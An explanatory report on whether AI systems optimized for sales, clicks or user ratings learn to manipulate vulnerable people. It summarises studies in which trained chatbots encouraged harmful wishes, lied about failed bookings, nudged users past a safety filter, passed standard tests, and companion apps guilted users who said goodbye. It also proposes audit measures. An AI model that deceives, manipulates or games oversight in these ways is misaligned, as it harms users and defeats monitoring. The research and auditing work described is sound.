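Say the mattress company's software can write a plain ad or a frightening one about bad sleep and heart disease. The plain ad has no effect, so 1% of the people who see it buy a mattress, as they would have anyway. About 2% of the audience lie awake worrying about their health, and the frightening ad gets 4% of them to buy. It puts off everyone else, so only 0.8% of them buy.

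| Who sees which ad | Worriers who buy | Others who buy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the plain ad | 1% | 1% | 1.00% |
| Everyone sees the frightening ad | 4% | 0.8% | 0.86% |
| Only worriers see the frightening ad | 4% | 1% | 1.06% |

A company that had to show everyone the same ad would drop a frightening one because it would lose sales. But a system that can see who is browsing at 3 a.m. does best by showing the frightening ad only to anxious people.

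A system can learn to manipulate particular people without anyone asking it to, because its reward records that somebody bought a mattress but not why. Software that writes ads produces many variants, and by chance some are a little more alarming than others. If the alarming ones sell better to people who browse at night, the next round of training makes such ads more likely for those people, and later rounds build on that. If an honest ad about the 100-night return policy sold better to them, the system would settle on that instead. So how much manipulation optimization produces depends on how often manipulation outsells honesty.

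The size of the vulnerable group hardly matters. The average purchase rate is:

average = share of worriers × their rate + share of others × their rate

The system can choose a different ad for each of the two groups, so the best ad for worriers is the same whether they make up 2% of the audience or half of it. A smaller group only takes a little longer to find. By the usual statistical standards, about 420 people per ad are enough to tell a 4% purchase rate from a 1% rate, and if 2% of users are worriers, a platform would find 420 of them among 21,000 users.

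### The targeted-manipulation study

The clearest demonstration is an experiment that rewarded a chatbot for user ratings instead of sales. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A training method called KTO then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. This repeated with the updated model until the ratings stopped improving. The researchers chose KTO because it can learn from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which companies get from their users for free.

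They built four settings, with 128,000 opening situations in total:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a user's wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Travel booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of the trip |
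| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The user making that choice and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and got more extreme as training went on.

In that experiment all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only some users did. The model could read a short background for each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model encouraged those users' harmful wishes and gave appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others. The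 effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable group shrank. It also appeared when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible, so the model seems able to use other consistent differences between the two groups.

Standard safety tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often missed this behaviour. The trained models' scores often barely changed, even when every user in training had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users had, the trained model scored the same as the original. The test questions don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, which would explain these results.

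One of the two countermeasures the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect.

The other countermeasure was to have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and nudged users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often failed to recognise this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and politics settings, it recognised and removed many harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that got through. The ad reviewers described earlier, who remove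 only the manipulation they recognise, would create the same pressure towards manipulation that gets past them.

The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers let a trained model think in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

The same team got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

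### Training on simulated sales

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared pitches for 1,024 new products with the original descriptions and flagged claims that misrepresented them. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't give the material.

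The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from two different training methods and are much less dramatic than they sound. The 6.3% is how far the trained Llama's win rate exceeded 50% when its pitches competed with the untrained model's, not a change in sales volume. The 14.0% is an increase from about 23 flagged pitches to about 27, out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 26 pitches from each model.

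El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated customers defined by demographic facts instead of short biographies. The results for text feedback were:

| Model and audience | Points above a 50% win rate | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biographies | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, demographics | 7.1 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen, biographies | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
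| Qwen, demographics | 7.8 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Average misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, audience and training method, though in several by less than the variation between checks. So training on sales probably makes pitches somewhat less honest. But misrepresentation doesn't seem to rise in proportion to sales. Qwen's largest gain in win rate came with almost no extra misrepresentation. Its largest rise in misrepresentation (57%) came from the simpler training method, which improved its win rate by less than a tenth of a point.

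Training on simulated votes and social media engagement gave mixed results. Qwen's rate of false details in news posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The sales gain carried over to real people's stated preferences. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, participants said that the trained Llama's description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't actually buy anything, so the experiment couldn't test whether buyers would discover a false claim, such as a watch case described as silicone, and return the product. The models also wrote one pitch per product for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether training on sales leads a model to single out vulnerable people.

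### Training on real people's responses

Companies have started doing this kind of training on real people. Their published results are less alarming, but they rarely include measurements of the effects that would cause alarm.

Meta trained an ad-writing model called AdLlama on Facebook clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They collected past ads that differed only in their text and trained one model to predict which text got more clicks. They then used its predictions as the reward for a second model that rewrites advertisers' text. In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers got either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. The click rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%), and the margin of error for that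 increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%.

AdLlama had little chance to exploit individuals. It wrote its text without information about who would read it, advertisers approved every variant, and it was trained in a single round on old data. It learned from clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. Divergent delivery, in which a platform shows different ads to different kinds of people, probably affected its training data, so some texts may have won because they reached people who click a lot. The main results cover clicks and the number of ads and variants that advertisers made, not whether the claims stayed accurate. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees.

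Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on the heart reactions that users can leave on its replies. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. In a live test, the version trained most strongly toward hearts got 28% more of them than the baseline but scored lower on Meta's own measures of helpfulness and safety. Training too strongly toward hearts also led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People tended to leave hearts when they were bonding with the AI, and the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave lower scores to replies that rightly refused a request. This is a mild version, with real users, of the pressure in the simulated therapy setting.

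The closest thing to training on real customers is Javo, a sales chatbot. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes training it on 4.6 million real shopping conversations to favour replies that came just before a customer moved toward buying over replies that came just before a customer stalled or left. Another 34,000 examples taught it not to invent discounts or product claims. From May to September 2026, an experiment on 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no chatbot, Javo, or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface and rules. At 20 of the sites, some visitors were instead assigned to human staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot, with a margin of error from 5.1% to 14.9%.

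Returns and complaints didn't rise. Auditors found forbidden pressure tactics, such as false urgency, in 0.01% of Javo's messages, compared with 0.05% of GPT-5.2's. This suggests that training on sales doesn't have to produce crude manipulation, at least when some of the training teaches honesty. A version of Javo trained without the honesty examples scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark (7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.01). But it completed only 58% of tasks in a test of following store policies, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the model before sales training.

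Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the study had no advance registration or independent statistical review. Javo earned 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 chatbot. If that comparison covers the same sites as the comparison with no chatbot, GPT-5.2 must have cut revenue per visitor by about 6%, which would be surprising for a shop assistant.

The audit provides some evidence about vulnerable people. The auditors read 2,000 randomly selected Javo conversations, about 40 of which would be with vulnerable customers if such customers made up 2% of the total. If Javo had used a forbidden tactic once in each of those 40, the rate would have been roughly 0.5% of messages, far above the 0.01% they found. But they weren't checking for true statements chosen to frighten a worried person. The study also excluded sites selling age-restricted products, and it planned to break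 down results by factors such as device, language and price, but not by vulnerability.

### How an ordinary lift can hide a harmed minority

In the mattress example, showing the frightening ad only to worriers raises the average purchase rate from 1.00% to 1.06%. That 6% lift is about the same as the median for purchases in the 2019–20 experiments, so the company would have no reason to investigate. In an audience of a million people, the campaign causes 600 extra purchases, all by the 20,000 worriers. That is 6 extra purchases per 10,000 people overall, but 3 per 100 among the worriers, three times the 1 in 100 suggested earlier as a threshold for concern.

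As with the casino and its compulsive gamblers, the sales figures would look the same if the ad had raised everyone's chance of buying to 1.06%. The way to tell the two campaigns apart is to sort people by something recorded before the test, such as how often they browse at night, and calculate the effect separately for each group. Two numbers then matter:

- **Largest subgroup effect** = the biggest difference between the test rate and the held-out rate in any group.
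- **Spread of effects** = √(sum over groups of: group's share of the audience × (group's effect − average effect)²).

For the frightening campaign, the largest subgroup effect is 3 percentage points and the spread is 0.42 points, which is seven times the average effect. For the ad that works equally on everybody, the largest subgroup effect equals the average effect and the spread is zero.

Measuring the right subgroup also takes far fewer people than measuring the average. Detecting a 6% average lift takes about 430,000 people in each half of the test. Detecting the effect on worriers takes only about 420 worriers in each half, which means 21,000 people per half. So an auditor who knows which subgroup to check needs no more data than the optimizer needed to find the weakness.

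An auditor who doesn't know which group to check may have to check many. Checking 100 groups requires a stricter standard of proof, which raises the required sample to about 1,000 worriers in each half, or 50,000 people. The largest of 100 noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so the auditor should confirm it with new people.

Rough categories can work too. If a category contains all the worriers but nine tenths of its members are other people, the effect within it is only 0.3 points, and detecting that takes about 100,000 people in each half of the test. But if the categories are unrelated to worrying, the effect will look similar in all of them, so a low spread is reassuring only if the groups are well chosen.

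The best way to group people may be by the message the software would pick for them. The platform could record that choice for each person before anyone sees an ad, including people in the held-out group, and then compare the effects by message. If the software has learned to send frightening ads to worriers, this grouping will identify them. For products people buy repeatedly, such as bets, it is also useful to compare how much the top 1% of spenders spend in the test group and in the held-out group, which doesn't require grouping people by message.

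A large subgroup effect, like a large tailoring gain, isn't proof of manipulation. Somebody still has to check how the messages use what the system knows. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, provide a way to do this. They gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers toward an option that the model wouldn't otherwise recommend. Each customer's message came in two versions that differed in one sentence, such as whether money was "extremely tight" or "not an issue". They then counted how often the reply used that sentence to pressure the customer:

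targeting = increase in pressure on vulnerable customers − increase in pressure on the others

Each increase is the change the hidden instruction caused. Across the nine open-source models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money, 6.7 points for anxious customers and −3.4 points for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, so the models didn't exploit every weakness. Twelve of the 15 models targeted anxiety or money trouble. One of OpenAI's models, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever followed the hidden instruction.

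The researchers didn't train these models to sell. A single sentence of instruction was enough to elicit the skill, so an optimizer would only have to reward it. An auditor could run the same paired messages through an ad-writing system before and after each round of optimization and treat a rising targeting score as a warning sign.

The test finds only the weaknesses that the auditor thinks to include. Jiang, Li and colleagues also trained software to spot this kind of exploitation in replies. It was right 79% of the time, while general-purpose models given the same task averaged 62% at best. It did worse on weaknesses that weren't in its training data.

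### What simulated users and small models can't show

The researchers designed the vulnerable users in the simulated therapy setting to reward encouragement, so the study is poor evidence of how many real people would do the same, or how strongly. But they didn't tell the model to look for the 2% of users who had this weakness, or to steer people away from booking once a filter removed the lies. It learned to do both in training. Their argument holds if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, which seems likely.

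Simulated people also differ from real ones, so the results could overstate or understate the risk. El and Zou point out that simulated audiences may prefer text that resembles their own style, and that real people can check facts and penalise false claims. Returns and complaints should therefore limit crude deception, but only when people notice it. Jiang, Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advisers with hidden goals increased the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Williams and colleagues mention a study in which training models on human evaluators' approval led them to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

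These experiments trained small models, so it is hard to predict what larger ones would do. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter model much better at persuading a simulated listener, but the model remained less persuasive than the leading ones. So a manipulative system could probably be more persuasive than the small-model experiments suggest. But it may be harder to produce through training, because newer models may be better at resisting bad incentives, as GPT-6.1-sol was at ignoring the hidden instruction.

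The simulations also provide little evidence of how well manipulation works on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model manipulates and how well the manipulation works, using participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In a study of 10,101 people that Jiang, Li and colleagues cite, how often a model manipulated didn't reliably predict how well the manipulation worked.

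These experiments also don't cover manipulation that builds up over months. The conversations in the targeted-manipulation study lasted one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and didn't produce much more harm.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model repeatedly on real purchases, given it information about who each customer was, and reported the effects on vulnerable groups. An outside team couldn't ethically run one, because it would have to allow the harm to measure it. A platform that already trains models this way could measure these effects in its existing holdout tests without exposing anyone to new ads.

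## Audits, leaks and complaints from advertising systems in use

Platforms haven't published the measurements that would show whether their ad systems have learned to manipulate particular people. The evidence from real systems comes from leaked documents, whistleblowers, complaints and outsiders who collect ads. Some of it is alarming, but it mostly shows people choosing manipulative tactics and software spreading them. No published case clearly shows an optimizer discovering a manipulative tactic by itself.

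### What traces to look for

Suppose the mattress company's software really had learned to frighten people who can't sleep. Its records should then contain some unusual numbers:

- **Matching gap** = share of people in a vulnerable state who see an appeal − share of everyone else who sees it. If half of the people browsing at 3 a.m. get the frightening ad and only 5% of others do, the gap is 45 percentage points.
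- **Winner drift** = share of winning ads that use fear, shame or urgency − share of all tested ads that use them. If 10% of the tested ads are frightening but 25% of the winners are, the drift is 15 points.
- **Regret on extra sales** = extra refunds ÷ extra sales, when a random half of the audience gets the new ads.

Like a tailoring gain, a matching gap can be innocent, so somebody still has to read the ads.

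Winner drift compares the share of frightening ads among the winners with their share among all the ads in the test. The comparison is needed because copywriters might be writing more frightening ads this year, which would raise both shares and leave the drift roughly unchanged. But if software writes new ads by learning from past winners, the whole pool can become more frightening, so an auditor should also track the pool from year to year.

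Buyers' regret is easy to miss in averages. Suppose a mattress company's old ads produce 1,000 sales and 50 refunds, and its new ads produce 1,100 sales and 90 refunds. The refund rate rises from 5% to about 8%, which a manager might blame on a bad batch of mattresses. But the new ads brought 40 extra refunds for 100 extra sales, a rate of 40%. The same calculation works for cancelled subscriptions, chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses at the customer's request), and surveys that ask buyers a month later whether they would buy again. It works badly for gambling because lost bets aren't refunded.

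### Scam ads that follow the people who click

The best evidence of a matching gap concerns fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints articles that Reuters published in November and December 2025, based on internal Meta documents. Meta's staff had projected that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud.

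Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged likely fraudsters below that threshold higher prices instead of banning them, so many of their ads kept running. According to the documents, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalization system chooses ads based on people's interests.

The optimizer found the people who responded to lies written by human fraudsters, presumably because it treats a click on an ad for a fake investment, like a click on any other ad, as a sign of interest in similar things.

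This evidence is fairly strong because it comes from Meta's own staff, though Reuters does not say how many more scam ads these people saw or how much money they lost. Some were probably just curious. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents presented "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it.

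The documents also show why complaints are a poor measure of harm. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Stone said user reports of scam ads had since fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop could mean there were fewer scams, or people had given up reporting them.

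A company's official definitions can also leave out harmful content. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest included offers of 80% off designer clothes and ads for fake concert tickets.

Payment records are more reliable because they don't depend on anyone using Meta's complaint form. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. This figure measures how much fraud passes through Meta, including through free posts and private messages, and gives little evidence of whether Meta's optimizer made the fraud more persuasive.

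Reuters reporter Horwitz tested Meta's controls by advertising an investment that supposedly returned 10% a week. Meta's Advantage+ software offered him ten AI-generated variants of the ad. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Meta suggested that he approve all ten. Its software would then test each one and move his ad spending to the best performers.

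Horwitz hadn't asked for an ad aimed at people who were short of money. But the software hadn't tested that line on his audience, so it had probably picked up a cliché from the many ads that use it. He declined the variants, so nobody knows whether the line would have done better than his own ad. His version ran, and one reply came from a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work".

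### Advertising to teenagers in low moods

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, told the US Senate in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025) that "emotional targeting" was widespread during her years at the company. Her memoir describes a confidential document that leaked in April 2017. She writes that Facebook was offering advertisers the chance to reach 13- to 17-year-olds when they felt "worthless", "insecure" or "like a failure", or were worried about their bodies.

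According to her written answers, Facebook inferred people's moods from their posts (including deleted ones), photos and private conversations, and from data it bought from brokers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* quotes her spoken testimony that advertisers know people are more likely to buy when they don't feel good about themselves. She suggested, for example, that a girl who deleted a selfie might be a good prospect for a beauty product.

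All Global News' *Meta Whistleblower* reports that Meta called the whistleblower's testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims." The company repeated its 2017 statement that it had "never used" the analysis to target ads and that the data were anonymous and aggregated.

Both sides accept that Facebook analysed teenagers' moods, but they disagree about what it did with the results. Wynn-Williams was close to the company's leaders, but she offers little proof that it targeted ads at teenagers based on their moods. She cites a patent application for inferring personality traits such as emotional stability, which shows only that Facebook had considered the idea. She also cites a 2016 guide that taught advertisers how to "tap into emotions", but marketing departments have long produced guides like that. Records of which ads teenagers saw in low moods and at other times would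 settle the question, but neither side has published any.

If her account is right, Facebook's staff identified the moods and sold access to them, and advertisers decided what to say. People choosing this tactic is arguably worse than an optimizer finding it, but it is weaker evidence about what optimizers do.

A modern ad system wouldn't need a category called "worthless", because a model trained on purchases could learn any tendency of girls who have just deleted a selfie to buy make-up. Nobody would have to write a sales document about it, so there would be no document to leak. The delivery records would still show that these girls were getting more make-up ads.

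### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

The most careful study of manipulation in a commercial product looks at AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user of six popular apps. After four exchanges, the pretend user said goodbye, and the researchers recorded how the companion replied. They did this 200 times per app and counted replies that used guilt, neediness, curiosity or similar pressure to keep the user talking:

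| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. The researchers had expected Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, to behave differently.

They then tested whether the tactics worked. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 people said goodbye to a chatbot that gave either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. People who got the polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Those who got "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60, and those who read that the chatbot had grabbed them by the arm sent 1.59.

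The people who stayed longer didn't enjoy themselves more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the pushier replies made people angry enough to argue. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving.

Three extra messages do little harm, and replying to "one more thing" is normal politeness. The participants were also paid and had no prior relationship with the chatbot. But the result matters for the regret measure because of a later experiment, in which 1,137 people imagined getting the same replies from an app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the arm-grabbing reply and 70 after "I exist solely for you". The average after "one more thing", the reply that had kept people talking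 longest, was 43, which is statistically indistinguishable from the neutral farewell.

An optimizer rewarded for time in the app and penalized for cancellations would drop manipulation that makes people cancel and keep manipulation that makes them stay longer. A low cancellation rate therefore doesn't show that an app isn't manipulating people, because the app may have dropped only the kinds they notice and resent.

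De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether optimization, the developers' instructions or some side effect of training produced these replies. The tactics appeared after four messages, in new accounts or fresh conversations, so the companions can't have been fitting them to what they knew about a long-term user. Character.ai also hosts characters that its users write, so some of the clinginess may be deliberate fiction. Repeating the audit every few months would help, because if the apps were optimizing for time spent, the "one more thing" replies should become more common and the arm-grabbing should disappear.

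### AI changes that advertisers hadn't approved

Meta's software has changed ads without the advertiser choosing the change. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* reports that the British clothing brand Snag Tights found AI-altered versions of its ads running on Meta after customers noticed them. *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026) reports that the brand's founder, Brie Read, said the AI had made models thinner and replaced Black models with white women. One altered ad showed a woman with three legs. Read said that Meta did this to 5% of an advertiser's ads even after she had opted out of every AI feature she could find.

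Other advertisers have had milder versions of the problem. The marketing agency Misfit found that the software had stretched a picture until grass seemed to grow over a client's patio. Another agency, Formada Social, said that AI features it had disabled came back on when it duplicated approved ads. Meta told Marketing Brew that it tests AI creative on a small share of ad impressions to improve performance and that advertisers can opt out in their account settings. An executive at Iced Media, an agency that works with Meta, told Parisi that she hadn't seen other cases of AI ads running without the advertiser's consent.

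Nobody at Snag chose thinner models, but the change may not have come from optimization either. Image generators tend to reproduce whatever is common in their training data, so the altered pictures may have shown thin, white models before Meta tested any of them. The winner-drift calculation could settle this, but only Meta has the discarded variants it requires. If thin models were as common among all the AI's variants as among the ones Meta went on to show widely, the image generator was responsible. If they were much more common among the widely shown variants, the testing favoured them, and the optimizer had learned to sell tights by making women feel worse about their bodies, or at least by showing them bodies unlike their own.

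Ads showing women with three legs are clumsy rather than manipulative, but it is worrying that the advertiser didn't know about them. A company can review its ads before they run and reject a frightening one, but that check fails if the software can change the ad afterwards.

### The ad that named owners' regret

Marketers publish some of their winning ads, which give a limited view of winner drift. Entrepreneur's *What Makes a Killer Meta Ad, According to Experts* (2026) shows four pairs of ads from Nove8, which makes a dog-training app and a fashion app. The company has $35 million in annual revenue and has run thousands of tests on Meta. An outside agency, Pilothouse Digital, explained why it thought each winning ad had won.

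| Losing ad | Winning ad | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Potty-training tips | "Regretting bringing a puppy home?" | 400% higher click rate |
| How to dress like a rich woman | Quiz: what kind of rich woman do you dress like? | 20% lower cost per customer |
| Stop your puppy biting in a day | Why puppies bite | 34% lower cost per customer |
| A wardrobe needs only ten pieces | A version for mothers | 80% lower cost per customer |

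Pilothouse concluded from the first pair that advertisers should name "the private crisis" behind the problem customers are willing to mention. It praised the quiz for phrases such as "nice, but hiding my body".

People wrote all of these ads, and Meta's software helped pick the winners. The examples don't show that testing favours fear or shame. In the third pair, the calm explanation beat the urgent promise, and Pilothouse credited its "low-threat" style. Four examples that a company selected from thousands also can't establish a trend. The 400% figure measures clicks, not sales. The ad for mothers reached a smaller, more interested audience, so its 80% figure reflects both better targeting and a better message.

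The puppy ad is a good test of where persuasion becomes exploitation. Naming a private worry isn't wrong in itself. Many new owners regret getting a dog and feel ashamed of it, and Nove8 says the ad reassured them that the tough moments are normal and easily overcome, which a vet might also say. Pilothouse describes the ad as selling relief, and someone who gets real relief from a dog-training app has made a reasonable purchase.

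The case against the ad depends on whether its other line, "Potty train in 3 days", is true. If it is true for most puppies, the ad offers an ashamed owner a real solution. If training usually takes much longer, the ad makes owners feel that they have failed, then sells them something that will make them feel that way again when three days aren't enough. The ad appeals to the same emotion in both cases, so a reviewer who looked only for emotional language could not tell them apart.

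How the ad reached the owner matters too. An ad that asks every dog owner about regret is a guess, and people can ignore it. Suppose instead that the software shows it to a woman because she searched last night for how to give a dog away. She never told the dog-training company about that search, and she may think the ad fits her situation by chance. This version is more covert, in the terms of Carroll and colleagues' four axes.

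The most practical test is whether buyers later change their minds. Nove8 could show the two ads to random halves of the same audience and compare how many subscribers cancel or ask for refunds within, say, two months. If the regret ad won 100 extra subscribers and 20 of them cancelled, which is the usual rate, it would be hard to call the ad exploitative. If 80 cancelled, the ad would have worked mostly by catching people at a bad moment.

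Nove8's co-founder told Entrepreneur that the company knows within an hour whether an ad is good. People usually take longer than that to regret a subscription, so a system that chooses which ads to keep after an hour will keep ads for subscriptions people later regret as readily as ads that help them.

### What audits of ad libraries can and can't establish

Outsiders can study ads without a company's help by searching its ad library, a public database of the ads that run on its platforms. This works well for counting banned ads. The Los Angeles Times' *China-linked AI ‘nudify’ ads flooded Facebook and Instagram, watchdog says* (2026) reports that a nonprofit, the Tech Transparency Project, found about 7,600 ads on Meta's platforms for apps that create fake sexual images of women. The nonprofit traced the ads to GatherOne, one of Meta's few advertising partners in China. Horwitz had used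 a GatherOne account for one of his scam tests. GatherOne said it complied with Meta's rules and would stop opening new accounts for such apps.

Audits can also estimate how many ads contain AI-made material. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, describes an audit by Resemble AI, which searched Meta's Ad Library for 509 companies in September 2026 and ran the results through its own detection software. The software flagged 3,379 of 37,768 images and videos (8.9%), and only two of those appeared in ads whose text mentioned AI. Resemble classed 70% of the fakes it labelled as realistic enough to pass for a real photo or video.

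Resemble sells detection software, so it benefits from a high number. It calls its rates a minimum because it didn't check the sound in most of the videos, but they are a minimum only if the software rarely flags real pictures. If it wrongly flagged 2% of real pictures, about 700 of the 3,379 would be mistakes. The count of two disclosures covers only the text of the ads, and Meta attaches its own "AI info" labels to some ads.

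Even perfect AI labels on ads would reveal very little about manipulation. New York has required ads to disclose AI-generated performers since June 9, 2026 (Protzmann, 2026, *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*). IAB (2026), a trade body for online advertising, asks for disclosure only when AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about authenticity, identity or representation. Chakrabarti, who works on AI labelling at Meta but was writing for himself, points out in *AI Labels Don’t Tell Consumers Whether An Ad’s Claims Are Real* that the same label can appear on an ad with a decorative background and on one with an entirely invented testimonial. Some rules would require a label on a truthful mattress ad with an AI-made bedroom, but a terrifying mattress ad that a person wrote and photographed would need none.

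The larger gap is that an ad library doesn't show how its ads were selected. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, 2026) describes a commercial for herbal supplements in which a cartoon landscaper sings about seducing the wife of a Jewish billionaire heir to learn the family's secret of longevity. The ad combines health anxiety with an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Somebody may have thought it was funny, or it may have beaten hundreds of milder ads in testing. Viewers can't tell which from the ad itself, and they can't tell who else saw it or whether those people bought anything.

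Meta also removes US commercial ads from the library once they stop running. Losing ads stop first, so the library gradually loses the ads an auditor would need to measure winner drift. An outsider could get around this by copying the library every day and checking whether the ads that run for months are more frightening than the ones that disappear within a week. Advertisers rarely keep paying for ads that don't work, so how long an ad runs is a rough measure of its success.

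Angus, Hayden and Carah (2026), in *Online ads are becoming harder to spot*, warn that regulators can't audit offers that only one person sees, or ads that disappear almost at once. They want ad archives to include the AI-made variations of each ad and accurate information about targeting and delivery.

Companies can also change what auditors see. Reuters reported that when Meta feared new rules in Japan, its staff identified the terms people there used to search the Ad Library for scams, repeated those searches, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wrote that they aimed to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and Meta later used the tactic in other countries. Stone replied that the ads disappeared from the platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. His reply is true of the deleted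 ads, but scams that nobody thought to search for would have kept running. Auditors should therefore vary their search terms and keep them secret.

### Haven't salesmen always done this?

Frightening and shaming people is an old sales technique, so ads that do it are poor evidence of anything new. Chakrabarti recalls a shaving-cream commercial from long before generative AI that claimed to show a test on sandpaper but used plexiglass. Pilothouse's advice about private crises could have come from a 1950s copywriting manual. Salesmen have also always fitted their pitch to the individual without software, as when a car dealer notices that a customer is nervous.

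Much of the evidence shows familiar kinds of manipulation. If Wynn-Williams is right, Facebook helped advertisers do what they would have done themselves if they could read teenagers' faces. Clingy AI companions behave like clingy people. The scams Reuters described are ordinary fraud, and the fraudsters would lie to somebody even without personalization.

A car dealer who exploits nervous customers has to recognise them himself, but the fraudsters on Meta needed to know nothing about their victims, because the software showed more scams to people who clicked on one. This targeting makes fraud easier for people who would be bad at it in person, even if the optimizer never generates a new false claim.

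If the software is only passing on old habits, winner drift and refunds per extra sale should both stay about the same from year to year. If both rose steadily while what people were writing did not change, the rise would be hard to blame on salesmen.

A sceptic could argue that nobody has caught an optimizer inventing a manipulative tactic in years of automated advertising. This is some evidence that it doesn't happen often, but the evidence would be much stronger if outsiders could see which ads the optimizer dropped and who was shown the ones it kept.

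## Who could observe the warning signs

Meta could measure all four warning signs with data it already has and a few new experiments. Everyone else can see only part of the evidence, and many of those who could see something useful have little incentive to publish it. The table shows what each possible observer could learn, whether or not anyone is looking now.

| Observer | Ads change each person more | Effects last or reach beliefs | Manipulation fitted to individuals | Messages improve faster than targeting |
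|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Yes | Yes, if they survey users | Yes | Yes |
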